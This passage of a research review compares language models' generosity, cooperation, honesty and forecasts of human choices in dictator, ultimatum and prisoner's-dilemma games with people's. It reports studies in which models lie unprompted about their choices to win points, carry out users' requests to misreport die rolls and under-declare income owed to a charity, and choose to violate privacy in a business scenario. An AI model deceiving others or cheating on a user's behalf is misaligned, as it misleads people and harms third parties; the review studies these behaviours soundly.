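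Newer models' choices between gambles fit this explanation. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people. Among the leading models, the choices of those trained to reason correlated at 0.86 to 1.00 with a rule that always picks the higher expected payoff. The correlations were below 0.5 for models built mainly for conversation, and 0.14 for people. Ge and colleagues also compared versions of the same open-weight models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that models that reason before answering are consistently more rational. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 99% of gambles that were better than the sure option and 3% of those that were worse, while GPT-4o mini took 83% of the better gambles and 54%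 of the worse ones.

Bini and colleagues tested models' own choices rather than their forecasts of people's. Larger and newer models answered questions about beliefs, such as how to update on evidence, more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of ten right and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. But on questions about preferences, such as the pair with $1,000 and $2,000, they answered more like people instead. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six, and Claude 3 Opus to four.

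Reasoning doesn't explain the generous forecasts, because no calculation leads to the conclusion that a fifth of people give everything away. The two errors may have different causes. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), larger versions of Qwen 2.5 reasoned more steps ahead but were not more selfish. In a repeated public goods game, the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size, while people's contributions fell.

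A model's predictions may also be biased towards what it would do itself. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o followed expected value almost equally closely when predicting people (0.94) and when answering as a participant (0.93). If so, a model that maximises expected value and shares money fairly would make both errors when predicting people. But this can only be part of the explanation, since the general-purpose models in *BehaviorBench* described human choices far more accurately than they imitated them.

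Gambles for charity could help to separate these explanations. A model could forecast how many people would choose a sure $40 for a food bank over a 50% chance of $100. A model that substitutes its own calculation for people's would overestimate how many gamble, because the gamble yields $50 on average. A model that predicts what people approve of would overestimate how many take the sure $40, if most people disapprove of gambling with a food bank's money, as they probably do. Researchers would need to ask people both what they would choose and what they approve of.

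## What do models do when the choice is their own?

When a language model divides money in a dictator game, it usually gives away about half, while people give 28% on average. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from eight developers on this game. Most typically split the money evenly, and when they didn't, they mostly favoured the other player. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 often gave away more than half. Only Qwen 2.5 had a stronger tendency to keep money for itself.

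Each model answered ten neutral wordings of the request ten times each, so these results don't depend on a single wording. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split whatever the amount or currency. Gemini's split was much less stable. It gave a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people give a smaller one, and it gave a far larger share when the currency was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin".

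Other studies found mostly similar results. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models all gave more than people did. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in *BehaviorBench* probably split the money evenly too.

Some models give less than people. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models in *What Do LLMs Want?* When the prompt addressed the model directly as the player, four gave roughly half and three gave between 29% and 36%. Llama 4 Maverick gave about 20%, Mistral Small 3.1 about 16%, and Gemma 3 nothing.

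### When the other player can refuse

Offers in the ultimatum game vary even more. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models divide sums from $10 to $10,000 and asked each for the smallest share it would accept as the responder.

| Model | Average offer | Change in the offer when the sum is ten times larger | Smallest share accepted |
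|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | none | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 points | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | −5.1 points | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 points | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 points | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 points | 36.3% |

People offer about 40% of the sum. Two of the six models offered well over half on average, which people rarely do, but four of the six kept a larger share as the sum grew. The averages include both games the model played for itself and games in which it advised a person.

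The models' explanations often present a generous offer as a way to avoid rejection. In one, Mistral recommends keeping $1 and offering $9 to make acceptance more likely. Avoiding rejection is a poor reason to offer so much, because every model offered more on average than the least it would have accepted itself. A smaller offer could therefore have satisfied a responder like the model. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training for helpfulness and politeness may have caused this excess, though they did not test that.

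*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten models with villagers in northeast India who had played for up to 20,000 rupees, or about 1,600 hours of local wages. The villagers offered only 19% on average, perhaps because the instructions pointed out that a proposer should offer as little as possible to a responder who cares only about money. The models received the same instructions but were also asked to respond as if they were human, so strictly speaking their answers are simulations of human choices rather than choices of their own.

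Five models offered clearly more than the villagers, ranging from 28% for GPT-3.5 to 45% for GPT-5.1. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.1 were close to the human average. Kimi K1.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered between 2% and 6%. The villagers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's already tiny offers fell steadily.

Each model also played a dictator game with nearly the same instructions. People usually give less in this game than they offer in the ultimatum game, but five of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more. Those two had offered 34% and 37% in the ultimatum game, so they must have given over a third of the money as dictators, even though the instructions stated that giving the minimum would earn them the most. A wish to avoid rejection can't explain this, because recipients in a dictator game can't refuse the money.

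### Cooperation depends on the developer

Most models tend to split money evenly, but they differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates between 69.0% and 71.5% for four leading Anthropic models, and between 1.5% and 6.3% for OpenAI's two newest small models. The Anthropic rates are nearly twice the averages the paper cites for people, who cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas and contribute about 38% of the available money in public goods games.

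This pattern matches *BehaviorBench*, in which the Claude models apparently always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and GPT-5.6 Sol probably never did. An average across all models could be close to the human rate even if no single model cooperated at that rate.

Models can also act more like people in their first moves than in later ones. In the public goods game in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, eight of eleven models began with contributions close to people's. But seven of the eleven contributed more in the last round than in the first, whereas people contribute less.

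### Reasoning makes models less cooperative

One likely reason for the differences is that some models reason at length before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four reasoning models with similar models not built to reason. Each model played several games 100 times for points.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the other player, who receives double. Giving therefore leaves the giver 100 points worse off, whatever the other player does. In the public goods game, four players each keep or contribute all of their 100 points. The pot doubles and is split equally among the four, so a contributor gets back only 50 points from her own contribution.

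| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Dictator game: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | Public goods game: cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

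In the dictator game, the reasoning models still gave about as much as people do, or more. In the other two games, all of them except Claude cooperated much less than people usually do. This may be partly because those games were all-or-nothing. A model that would give 30 points out of 100 in the dictator game has to choose between 0 and 100 in the others.

The paired models may differ in more than reasoning, so for a cleaner test, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason in steps before it chose in the public goods game. With 15 steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again also cut cooperation by more than half. The prompt didn't tell GPT-4o to maximise its points, but one of its chains of reasoning ended with a step about ensuring self-interest. Similarly, in a dictator game run by Cook and colleagues, Phi-4 gave about 54%, while the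 two versions of it with further training in reasoning gave about 35%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the other model that played both with and without reasoning, cooperated about as often either way, so reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model selfish. DeepSeek-V3 defected almost every time even without reasoning.

Less cooperation left the models worse off as a group. In ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned about five times as many points as groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from GPT-4o's contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

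DeepSeek-R1 gave 28% in Li and Shirado's dictator game but almost always gave nothing in Polachek and colleagues' version. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Li and Shirado told the model that the best strategy was uncertain, while Polachek and colleagues told it how to leave with the most money. A model that reasons carefully about its instructions may be especially sensitive to such a hint.

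### Does reasoning also make models less honest?

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It tested models from Google, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI on dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model has to choose between giving the colleague credit and accepting the praise.

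When the models answered immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and were generally less likely to do so the more they stood to lose by it. Writing out their reasoning first made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but its length made little difference.

In these dilemmas, unlike in Li and Shirado's games, the user makes the choice and would lose the raise, so the model is recommending what someone else should do. The dishonest option is also easy to recognise as wrong, because it means taking credit for a colleague's work. The games are described only in terms of points, and working through the payoffs shows that a model always earns more by keeping its points. No similar calculation shows that someone should give up a raise to be honest.

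Yuan and colleagues think reasoning works partly the way rewording the dilemma or having the model answer again does, by giving the model more chances to leave an unstable answer. Both of those changes reversed dishonest recommendations much more often than honest ones. The written reasoning doesn't seem to work by building a case for honesty. When another model read the reasoning with the conclusion removed and guessed the recommendation, it identified 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the dishonest ones, which is about chance.

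#### Lies that nobody asked for

Reasoning had the opposite effect when models could lie to win a game. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) had 18 models choose between options A and B and then write a message to the other player, who had not chosen yet. In the main game, one player's gain was the other's loss, so a model that had chosen A could gain by writing that it had chosen B.

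All 18 models misstated their choice in at least some conditions. Eleven did so significantly more often in this game than in one where every payoff was zero. Eleven also misstated their choice more often when the message could still affect the other player's choice than when it arrived too late to matter. Random mistakes would not follow that pattern. Versions of Mistral Small and Qwen 3 trained to reason misstated their choices substantially more often than the ordinary versions.

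The prompt told the models to maximise their own points, which gave them a reason to lie without instructing them to. Most people also wouldn't condemn bluffing in a game like this. Still, a reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced misstatements in eight models and eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo. No people played these games, so it is unclear whether the models lied more or less than people would have.

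The two experiments suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the task. Reasoning seems to make models more honest when they advise someone about an ordinary moral problem, and more deceptive when they have a score to maximise and a false message would raise it.

### Cheating on a user's behalf

Models and people differ most in how often they carry out a request to cheat. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), people could have a person or a machine report die rolls for them, and higher reports paid them more. 390 people wrote instructions for human and machine agents, and another 975 people acted as the human agents. These human agents saw the rolls and earned more if they followed their instructions.

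When the instructions asked for honest reports, people and models nearly always complied. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time. Many human agents reported honestly, even though this cost them money.

Köbis and colleagues then repeated the experiment with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross, so an agent who under-reported the income took money from a charity. The four models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing, compared with about 95% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task. Human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks.

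Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance. The most effective was a sentence at the end of the user's message forbidding false reports in that task. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. GPT-4 was the easiest of the four to dissuade, and in the die-roll task it usually refused after any of the warnings.

#### Why obeying is not the same as cheating for oneself

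A model that reports a six on request makes a false statement, but the user decided that cheating was worthwhile and receives the money. The same models reported honestly when users asked them to, so the 98% mostly measures obedience. It isn't comparable to the share of people who cheat for themselves, which was about 5% in this study's version of the die-roll task.

Köbis and colleagues didn't measure C for cheating, because they never asked the models for a report without any instruction about honesty. Their models should be compared with the human agents, who had the same instructions and also had to decide whether to lie for someone else. The models were much more willing to cheat than those human agents.

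Users often set a goal and leave the method open, which falls between asking for a lie and saying nothing. In two earlier experiments in the same paper, people could set a simple reporting program anywhere on a dial from maximum accuracy to maximum profit. About 15% chose full accuracy, while about 75% wrote honest rules when they had to specify each report. The programs were not language models, so it is unclear whether a language model would cheat if a user only asked it for a good profit.

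### When the moral choice costs money

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested whether models cooperate more when defecting would be clearly wrong. They rewrote the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game as business stories. The models played named characters, such as the head of a technology company, so the choices were not quite their own, but the prompts gave the characters no explicit goals.

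In one story, two rival companies compete for 100 new users a month and can train their AI models on private data without permission. If both respect privacy, each gains 50 users. If only one does, it gains 25 and its rival gains 75. If both violate privacy, each gains only 30 because of the scandal. A company therefore gains more users by violating privacy, whatever its rival does. In one reply printed in the paper, GPT-4o chooses to violate privacy for the competitive advantage.

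Averaged over three such stories, the share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% for Qwen3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o mini. All nine models cooperated more in the stories than in a neutral version of the games, so they responded to the moral content, though some responded very little. GPT-4o's rate rose from 20% to 68%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 34% to 56%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 1% to 15%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because half of the opponents always cooperated and half always defected. A model that copied its opponent's previous move would score about 50% even if it ignored privacy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's moves matched the opponent's previous move 76% of the time, the most of any model, so much of its 56% may be reciprocity. The mix of opponents may also help explain why GPT-4o cooperated so little in the neutral games, even though it cooperated 95% of the time in Li and Shirado's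 one-round prisoner's dilemma.

Most models made moral choices most often in the story about reporting earnings truthfully to a business partner and least often in the one about privacy, where the harm fell on users outside the game. They also made fewer moral choices when a low payoff could end the simulation early. No people played these games either, so a rate of 76% may not be high by human standards.

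### What does a choice mean when nothing is at stake?

A model playing a dictator game loses nothing real by giving money away and gains nothing by keeping it. Its choice is therefore weak evidence of how selfish it is, whether it splits the money evenly or gives none.

Economists usually infer what people value from what they give up. Cook and colleagues applied this method to models, using a formula based on work by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If a dictator gives away a share *p* of the money, the value of that choice to her is

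*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − α × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − β × max(2*p* − 1, 0).

The first term is the money the dictator keeps. The second is her discomfort at having more than the other player, and the third is her discomfort at having less. As long as she has more than half, each percentage point she gives away reduces her share by one point and narrows the gap between the players by two, so giving more is worthwhile if 2α is greater than 1. A dictator with α above 0.5 will therefore split the money evenly, and one with α below 0.5 will keep it all, apart from some random variation.

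Cook and colleagues cite estimates that put α, which measures aversion to having more than others, at about 0.42 for people. Of the nine models they could fit, eight had values between 1.5 and 3.7, and Llama 4 Maverick had a value of about 0.17. They couldn't estimate α for Gemma 3 because it always gave nothing. Taken literally, these values mean the aversion is several times as strong in most of the fitted models as it is in people.

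But α is a rate of exchange between money and fairness, and money probably has no value to a model. A human participant with a higher α takes home less money, whereas a model's α only summarises how it answers this kind of question. Cook and colleagues themselves write that models "don't actually want anything".

Araujo and Uhlig had each model in their ultimatum game either play for itself or advise a person, who could feel the loss of any money given away. With $10 to divide with another AI, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of it when playing for itself and suggested offering about 20% when advising. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 mini and the smaller Llama also suggested lower offers than they made for themselves, while Gemma 3 and Mistral hardly changed on average.

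Cook and colleagues found similar differences in the dictator game. Llama 4 Scout gave about 46% as the player but advised giving about 1%. OLMo 2 and the standard version of Phi-4 gave about half as players and also advised giving about half.

So some models seem to be generous only when the money belongs to nobody. The evidence isn't conclusive, because advising is a different job from playing, and even a generous person might tell a client how to keep the most money if she thought the client wanted that. Either way, a model's advice is a better guide to what it would do with a user's money than its choices in a game it plays for itself.

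The lack of stakes matters less in tests of honesty. If a die lands on two and a model reports a six, the report is false whether or not anyone is paid, and it will mislead anyone who relies on it. But a study without stakes cannot measure how much a model would give up to avoid lying.

Models exceed human generosity most clearly in the dictator game, where many give about half even though the recipient can't reject the offer. Several models give less than people, however, and those that reason first are often close to the human average. In the ultimatum game, some models offer far more than people and others far less. Claude models mostly cooperate more often than people, while DeepSeek-R1 and the small OpenAI models cooperate much less often. None of these studies shows that models are more honest than people, and in the one that compared them directly, models were far more willing to cheat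 when asked.

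## Does the same model expect selfishness and choose generosity?

When six language models answered questions about witnessing a crime, they nearly always chose to report it but expected people to report it only about half the time. That fits the hypothesis that the same model expects selfishness and chooses generosity, but nobody measured how many people would have reported the crime. In the main study of cooperation, GPT cooperated more than people did, but it also expected people to cooperate more than they did.

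A full test needs the same model's prediction of what people will do and its own choice, along with data on what people actually do in the same task. Few studies have all three, and there seem to be none on giving or cheating.

### Cooperating when the other player has already moved

Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding GPT's hidden 'rationality' of cooperation*, used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. This makes the second player's choice easier to interpret than a choice in the ordinary game, because she can't be defecting out of fear that the other player will. A press release, Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE's *Artificial intelligence GPT behaves more cooperatively than humans in decision making situations*, gives the second players' cooperation rates:

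| First player's move | People (H) | GPT-3.5 (C) | GPT-4 (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 47% | 65% | 93% |
| Defected | 16% | 69.5% | 68.5% |

C − H is positive in all four comparisons. For GPT-4, it is 46 points after cooperation and 52.5 after defection. People cooperated much less with someone who had just defected, while GPT-3.5 cooperated slightly more.

To measure F, the researchers also asked GPT, as the first player, how likely a human second player was to cooperate. Bauer explains in *GPT cooperates more than humans, finds research* that the estimate depended on GPT's first move. GPT overestimated human cooperation, and its estimates were also higher than human players' estimates of each other. Neither the press release nor Bauer's article gives figures for the forecasts, so we know that F − H is positive but not how large it is, and we can't calculate C − F. *Can GPT Mimic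 Human Preferences?* (Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld, 2025) reports the same pattern in a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, which cooperated more than people did and overestimated human cooperation.

So these models chose generously, as the hypothesis predicts, but they did not forecast realistic selfishness.

### Reporting a friend's crime

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) comes closer to the hypothesised pattern. Each prompt described someone who witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes ranged from padding a travel expense by $20 to beating a person so badly that he needs hospital care. The prompt then ended with one of three questions:

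- Is it right to report it in that situation?
- Do people report it in that situation?
- Do you report it in that situation?

The researchers asked six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 432 versions of each question. On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time to the questions about what is right and about "you", and around 50% of the time to the question about people. C − F was therefore about 40 points or more.

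The forecasts also depended much more on who had committed the crime. When a witness's best friend had broken into a house and stolen the valuables, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him was right but that people don't do it, citing loyalty. The models' own choices stayed close to their judgements of what is right.

However, H is missing. Four human annotators judged whether the crime *should* be reported in 80 of the scenarios, but not whether they or anyone else would report it. The 50% forecast could therefore be accurate, far too high or far too low.

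A score of 50% means that the model expected most witnesses to report the crime in about half the scenarios. It isn't a forecast of the reporting rate either. If 60% of witnesses in each scenario would report the crime, a perfectly informed model would answer yes every time, because that is what most people would do, and its score would be 100%.

C also has a problem, because the prompt describes the criminal as "their" best friend or sibling, meaning the witness's, and then asks the model what "you" do. The models gave loyalty as the main reason for people's silence, but loyalty hardly applies to a language model, which has no sibling to betray. Much of the 40-point gap may therefore come from the model having nothing to lose.

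The gap appeared in three of the four tested versions of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Those three chose to report more often than they predicted people would, by 21 to 48 percentage points. The fourth predicted a 75% reporting rate for people but chose to report 60% of the time itself.

### Opposite gaps in two 2026 models

Huang and colleagues' *BehaviorBench* allows a rough comparison for newer models. In its prisoner's dilemma, about 43% of people cooperated, Claude Opus 5 apparently cooperated every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol probably never did. When the same models forecast human choices, their forecasts were 8.9 and 6.5 points from the human distribution on average across seven games. If their forecasts for the prisoner's dilemma were about that accurate, the three quantities would be:

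| | H | F | C | C − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 43% | 34% to 52% | 100% | +48 to +66 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% | 36% to 50% | 0% | −36 to −50 points |

If the forecasts for this game are about as accurate as average, Claude would fit the hypothesis well, and GPT-5.6 Sol would do the reverse, expecting a fair amount of cooperation but choosing to defect. The forecasts could be much worse than average. But the two models' own choices differ by 100 points, so both could be close to their forecasts only if at least one forecast were wildly wrong. The same answer to this section's question is therefore unlikely to hold for all models.

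### A forecast between what people do and what the model does

GPT-4's forecasts for the dictator game, which averaged 42.4% when people gave 30.6%, raise a different question. Capraro and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4 to play, so assume again, for illustration, that it would give 50%, as its successor GPT-4o did in Li and Shirado's version of the game. The forecast then lies

(F − H) / (C − H) = 11.8 / 19.4 = 61%

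of the way from H to C.

It is tempting to read this as projection, in which the model starts with some knowledge of people and then shifts its forecast towards what it would do itself. Let *K* be the forecast the model would make from its knowledge of people alone, and *w* the weight on its own choice:

F = (1 − *w*) × *K* + *w* × C.

If *K* is accurate (30.6%), *w* is 0.61. But *K* may already be too high, for instance because of the text the model learned from. If *K* is 37%, *w* falls to 0.42, and if *K* is 42.4%, there is no projection. We can't tell from a single forecast which of these cases is true.

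Alternatively, one bias from training may raise both F and C without either affecting the other. Human feedback could push the model towards giving half and, separately, towards forecasting that people are generous.

The average may also fall between 30.6% and 50% by coincidence. If something unrelated to GPT-4's own choice makes it overestimate how many people give everything, the average could as easily have been above 50% or below 30.6%.

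#### How to tell these explanations apart

The best test would change C, the model's own giving, while leaving its information about people the same. Suppose a researcher tells the model to keep most of the money whenever it plays, and its giving falls from 50% to 20%. If the model projects its own choice onto people with a weight of 0.61, its forecast for them should fall by about 18 points, from 42% to 24%. If a shared training bias or an accident explains the original forecast, the forecast should stay near 42%.

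The instruction might also lower the forecast just by mentioning selfishness. A second prompt that mentions selfish players without telling the model how to play would measure that effect. Steering the model's internal activity could change C without mentioning selfishness at all.

Comparing many models is easier but less informative. Gemma 3 gave nothing in Cook and colleagues' dictator game. With accurate knowledge of people and a weight of 0.61, it would forecast average giving of only 12%. If models that give little consistently forecast that people give little, that would rule out coincidence. It would not distinguish projection from a shared bias, because training might have lowered both giving and forecasts in some models.

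Bauer and colleagues' game would also make a good test, because the two models' choices differed after cooperation but not after defection. With accurate knowledge of people and the same weight of 0.61, projection predicts these forecasts:

| First player's move | H | Predicted F, GPT-3.5 | Predicted F, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 47% | 58% | 75% |
| Defected | 16% | 49% | 48% |

GPT-4 should be 17 points more optimistic than GPT-3.5 about how people respond to cooperation, but no more optimistic about how they respond to defection. If one model were biased toward optimism about people in general, the difference would probably appear for both cooperation and defection.

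#### Evidence against strong projection

The full distribution of GPT-4's dictator-game forecasts counts against a simple form of projection. If GPT-4 always split the money evenly and gave its own choice a weight of 0.61, it would forecast that about 71% of people split evenly (0.39 × 25.9% + 0.61 × 100%). It forecast 15.7%, less than the actual share. Projection could explain the average forecast, but only if GPT-4's own choices were distributed much like its forecast, with many in which it gave away all the money.

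The whistleblowing results also limit how much projection there can be. If a model chooses to report 90% of the time and its forecast gives that choice a weight of 0.61, its own tendency alone adds 55 points, which is more than the models' average forecast of about 50%. Two of the OLMo versions chose to report 61% and 53% of the time but answered yes only 13% and 11% of the time when asked whether people would, so their weight can't be more than 0.21. These limits are approximate because the figures are shares of yes answers rather than forecast rates, but a weight as high as 0.61 isn't a general feature of language models.

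GPT-4o's predictions about gambles are similar to its own answers as a participant, but this doesn't settle the question, because calculating expected value in both cases would produce the same similarity.

#### Do models think too well of people?

Two studies of how models explain people's conduct offer some support for a shared bias. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), people and models read about someone who either exposes wrongdoing or stays silent, then rated that person's character and motives. The models' character ratings correlated closely with people's, mostly at 0.90 or above when the models gave them in the first person. But the models rated prosocial motives 1.13 points higher than people did, and self-interested motives 0.91 points lower. Every model also rated prosocial motives higher when the person exposed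 wrongdoing than when they stayed silent, whereas people's ratings hardly changed.

The models thus gave a flattering picture of whistleblowers without predicting anyone's conduct or making a choice themselves. A bias that affects all three kinds of answer would explain this.

The bias would have to be selective, though. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), a model simulated survey respondents answering questions about a potential whistleblower at a clinic. When he reported the problem, the model rated him as more benevolent than people did, but when he stayed silent, it rated him lower than people did on every motive, including the benevolent ones. This looks more like approval of people who do the right thing than a generally kind view of human nature.

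Projection is still possible even here. A model that would itself report wrongdoing might attribute its own stated reasons to others who report it, and rate those who don't lower.

### How people predict themselves and others

People also give different answers about themselves and others. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou*", asked people to predict how they and their peers would behave when they had the chance to be generous, and compared the predictions with what happened. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the figures, along with those from a later experiment by Balcetis and Dunning in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces:

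| Situation | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for peers | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Pick up jigsaw pieces, alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Pick up jigsaw pieces, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

People overestimated their own generosity in every case, by 23 to 67 points. They also overestimated their peers' generosity, but by less, 3 to 27 points. Like GPT-4 in the dictator game, they misjudged the level of generosity but predicted the pattern roughly correctly. They expected a group to reduce other people's helping by 22 points, and it fell by 27, but they expected no effect on their own.

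Epley and Dunning trace part of the difference to base rates, meaning how common a behaviour is. People readily used base rates to predict what others would do but were reluctant to apply them to themselves. For example, a student who learns that few people buy daffodils lowers her estimate of how many classmates will buy one but still expects to buy one herself.

#### Overestimating self-interest

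Other research suggests that people are too cynical about each other. In *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest*, Miller and Ratner (1998) found that participants overestimated how much a payment would increase others' willingness to give blood. Participants also overestimated how much others' attitudes depend on what they personally stand to gain or lose.

The two findings are compatible because Miller and Ratner's concerns the effect of an incentive, while Epley and Dunning's concerns how many people act generously. Someone can overestimate both how many people buy daffodils and how many more would buy one if they were paid to. The benchmark for willingness to give blood is also self-reported, so if people overestimate their own generosity, as Epley and Dunning found, some of the apparent cynicism about others may be accurate.

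GPT-4's forecasts for the dictator game resemble the first mistake. To test for the second, a researcher could ask a model how many people would give blood with and without payment, then compare the predicted difference with the real one.

#### Where the comparison with models fails

A gap between F and C doesn't show that models, like people, are "holier than thou". The first column for people contains predictions, and most of the people who wrongly predicted that they would buy a daffodil were mistaken about themselves. C is what a model does, so its difference from F isn't a mistake about anyone.

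People's average choice is H by definition, because they are the population being predicted. C − H is therefore zero for people, but it can take any value for a model.

This also makes projection more reasonable in people than in models. A person's own choice is some evidence of what others do, because she is a person too. If she considered every rate of donating equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule she should estimate that two-thirds of people donate if she does and one-third if she doesn't. A chatbot isn't a person, so its own choice is much weaker evidence of what people do.

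The closest equivalent to Epley and Dunning's result would be a gap between what a model predicts it will do and what it does. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reports such a gap across 24 models, which described themselves as 77.5% altruistic on average but behaved altruistically 65.6% of the time. Even so, the models may not be misjudging themselves in the way people do, because *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about capable AI agents in general.

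## How do "you", "a person" and an assigned character change the answer?

In the crime-reporting study, the models answered questions about "people" and "you" very differently, even though the questions differed by only a few words. Asking for advice or giving the model a character to play can also change the answer, because each wording sets a different task.

### One cheating scenario in five wordings

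Suppose a participant in a study rolls a die in private and receives $1 for each point she reports. She rolls a two, and nobody can check. A researcher can put this situation to a model in at least five ways:

| Wording | Question, after the rules | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct address | You rolled a two. What number do you report? | The model's own choice (C) |
| Advice | I rolled a two. What number should I report? | What the model recommends to someone who would keep the money |
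| Judgment | Ana rolled a two and reported a six. Was that wrong? | What the model approves of |
| Prediction | Of 1,000 people who roll a two, how many report a higher number? | The model's forecast (F) |
| Character | You are Ana, a nurse who is short of money. You rolled a two. What number do you report? | One reply in a simulation |

The five answers can differ without contradicting each other. A model could report a two itself, advise the user to do the same, condemn Ana, forecast that 400 of 1,000 people will exaggerate, and report a six when playing Ana. Only the forecast can be factually wrong. A model that reported a six itself and then condemned Ana would be inconsistent, but not wrong about how people behave.

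Some wordings fall between these types. "What will a typical person report?" sounds like a request for a forecast, but the answer can't express a rate. Changing "will" to "should" makes it a request for a judgment. "Imagine you are taking part in an experiment" could request either the model's own choice or a simulation.

The effect of viewpoint depends on the model and the task. Llama 4 Scout was far less generous as an adviser than as a player. GPT-4o, however, treated gambles much the same way whether it was predicting a person's choice or answering as a participant.

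### From first person to third person

In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma compared first-person and third-person versions of the dictator game in ten models. The first-person prompt began "You are an individual living in the United States" and added a random profile, with details such as age, income, occupation and personality type. In the third-person version, the model received the same kind of profile but had to predict the person's behaviour from its knowledge of people.

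Ma then checked whether 14 factors affected giving in the same direction as in human studies. People give more to friends than to strangers, for example, and a smaller share when more money is at stake. Only 12 factors could match, because human studies disagree about income and people have no equivalent of a model's randomness setting. Llama 3.1 405B matched the human direction on ten factors in both versions. GPT-4o matched on two in the first person and four in the third.

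Switching to the third person therefore made little difference to these scores, but the comparison isn't a clean test of C against F. The first-person prompt assigned a human identity, so it produced a simulation. The third-person prompt began with a request for a prediction but ended with a question about how much the decision-maker "should" transfer, so a model could have answered with either a prediction or a recommendation.

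The first-person results show that a human identity alone isn't enough to make a model give as people do. None of the personal details in the profile had a significant effect on how much GPT-4o gave. It gave more when it would meet the recipient afterwards and less when it could also take money, as people do, but it gave a larger share when the stakes were higher. Most of the models' gifts were either nothing or half the money. People favour those amounts too, but their gifts vary more.

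The personality results are weaker evidence. Ma used Myers–Briggs types, such as introvert or extravert, but inferred their effects on giving from studies that used a different personality test, so some of the mismatches may come from errors in the benchmark.

### Judging someone who reasons the same way

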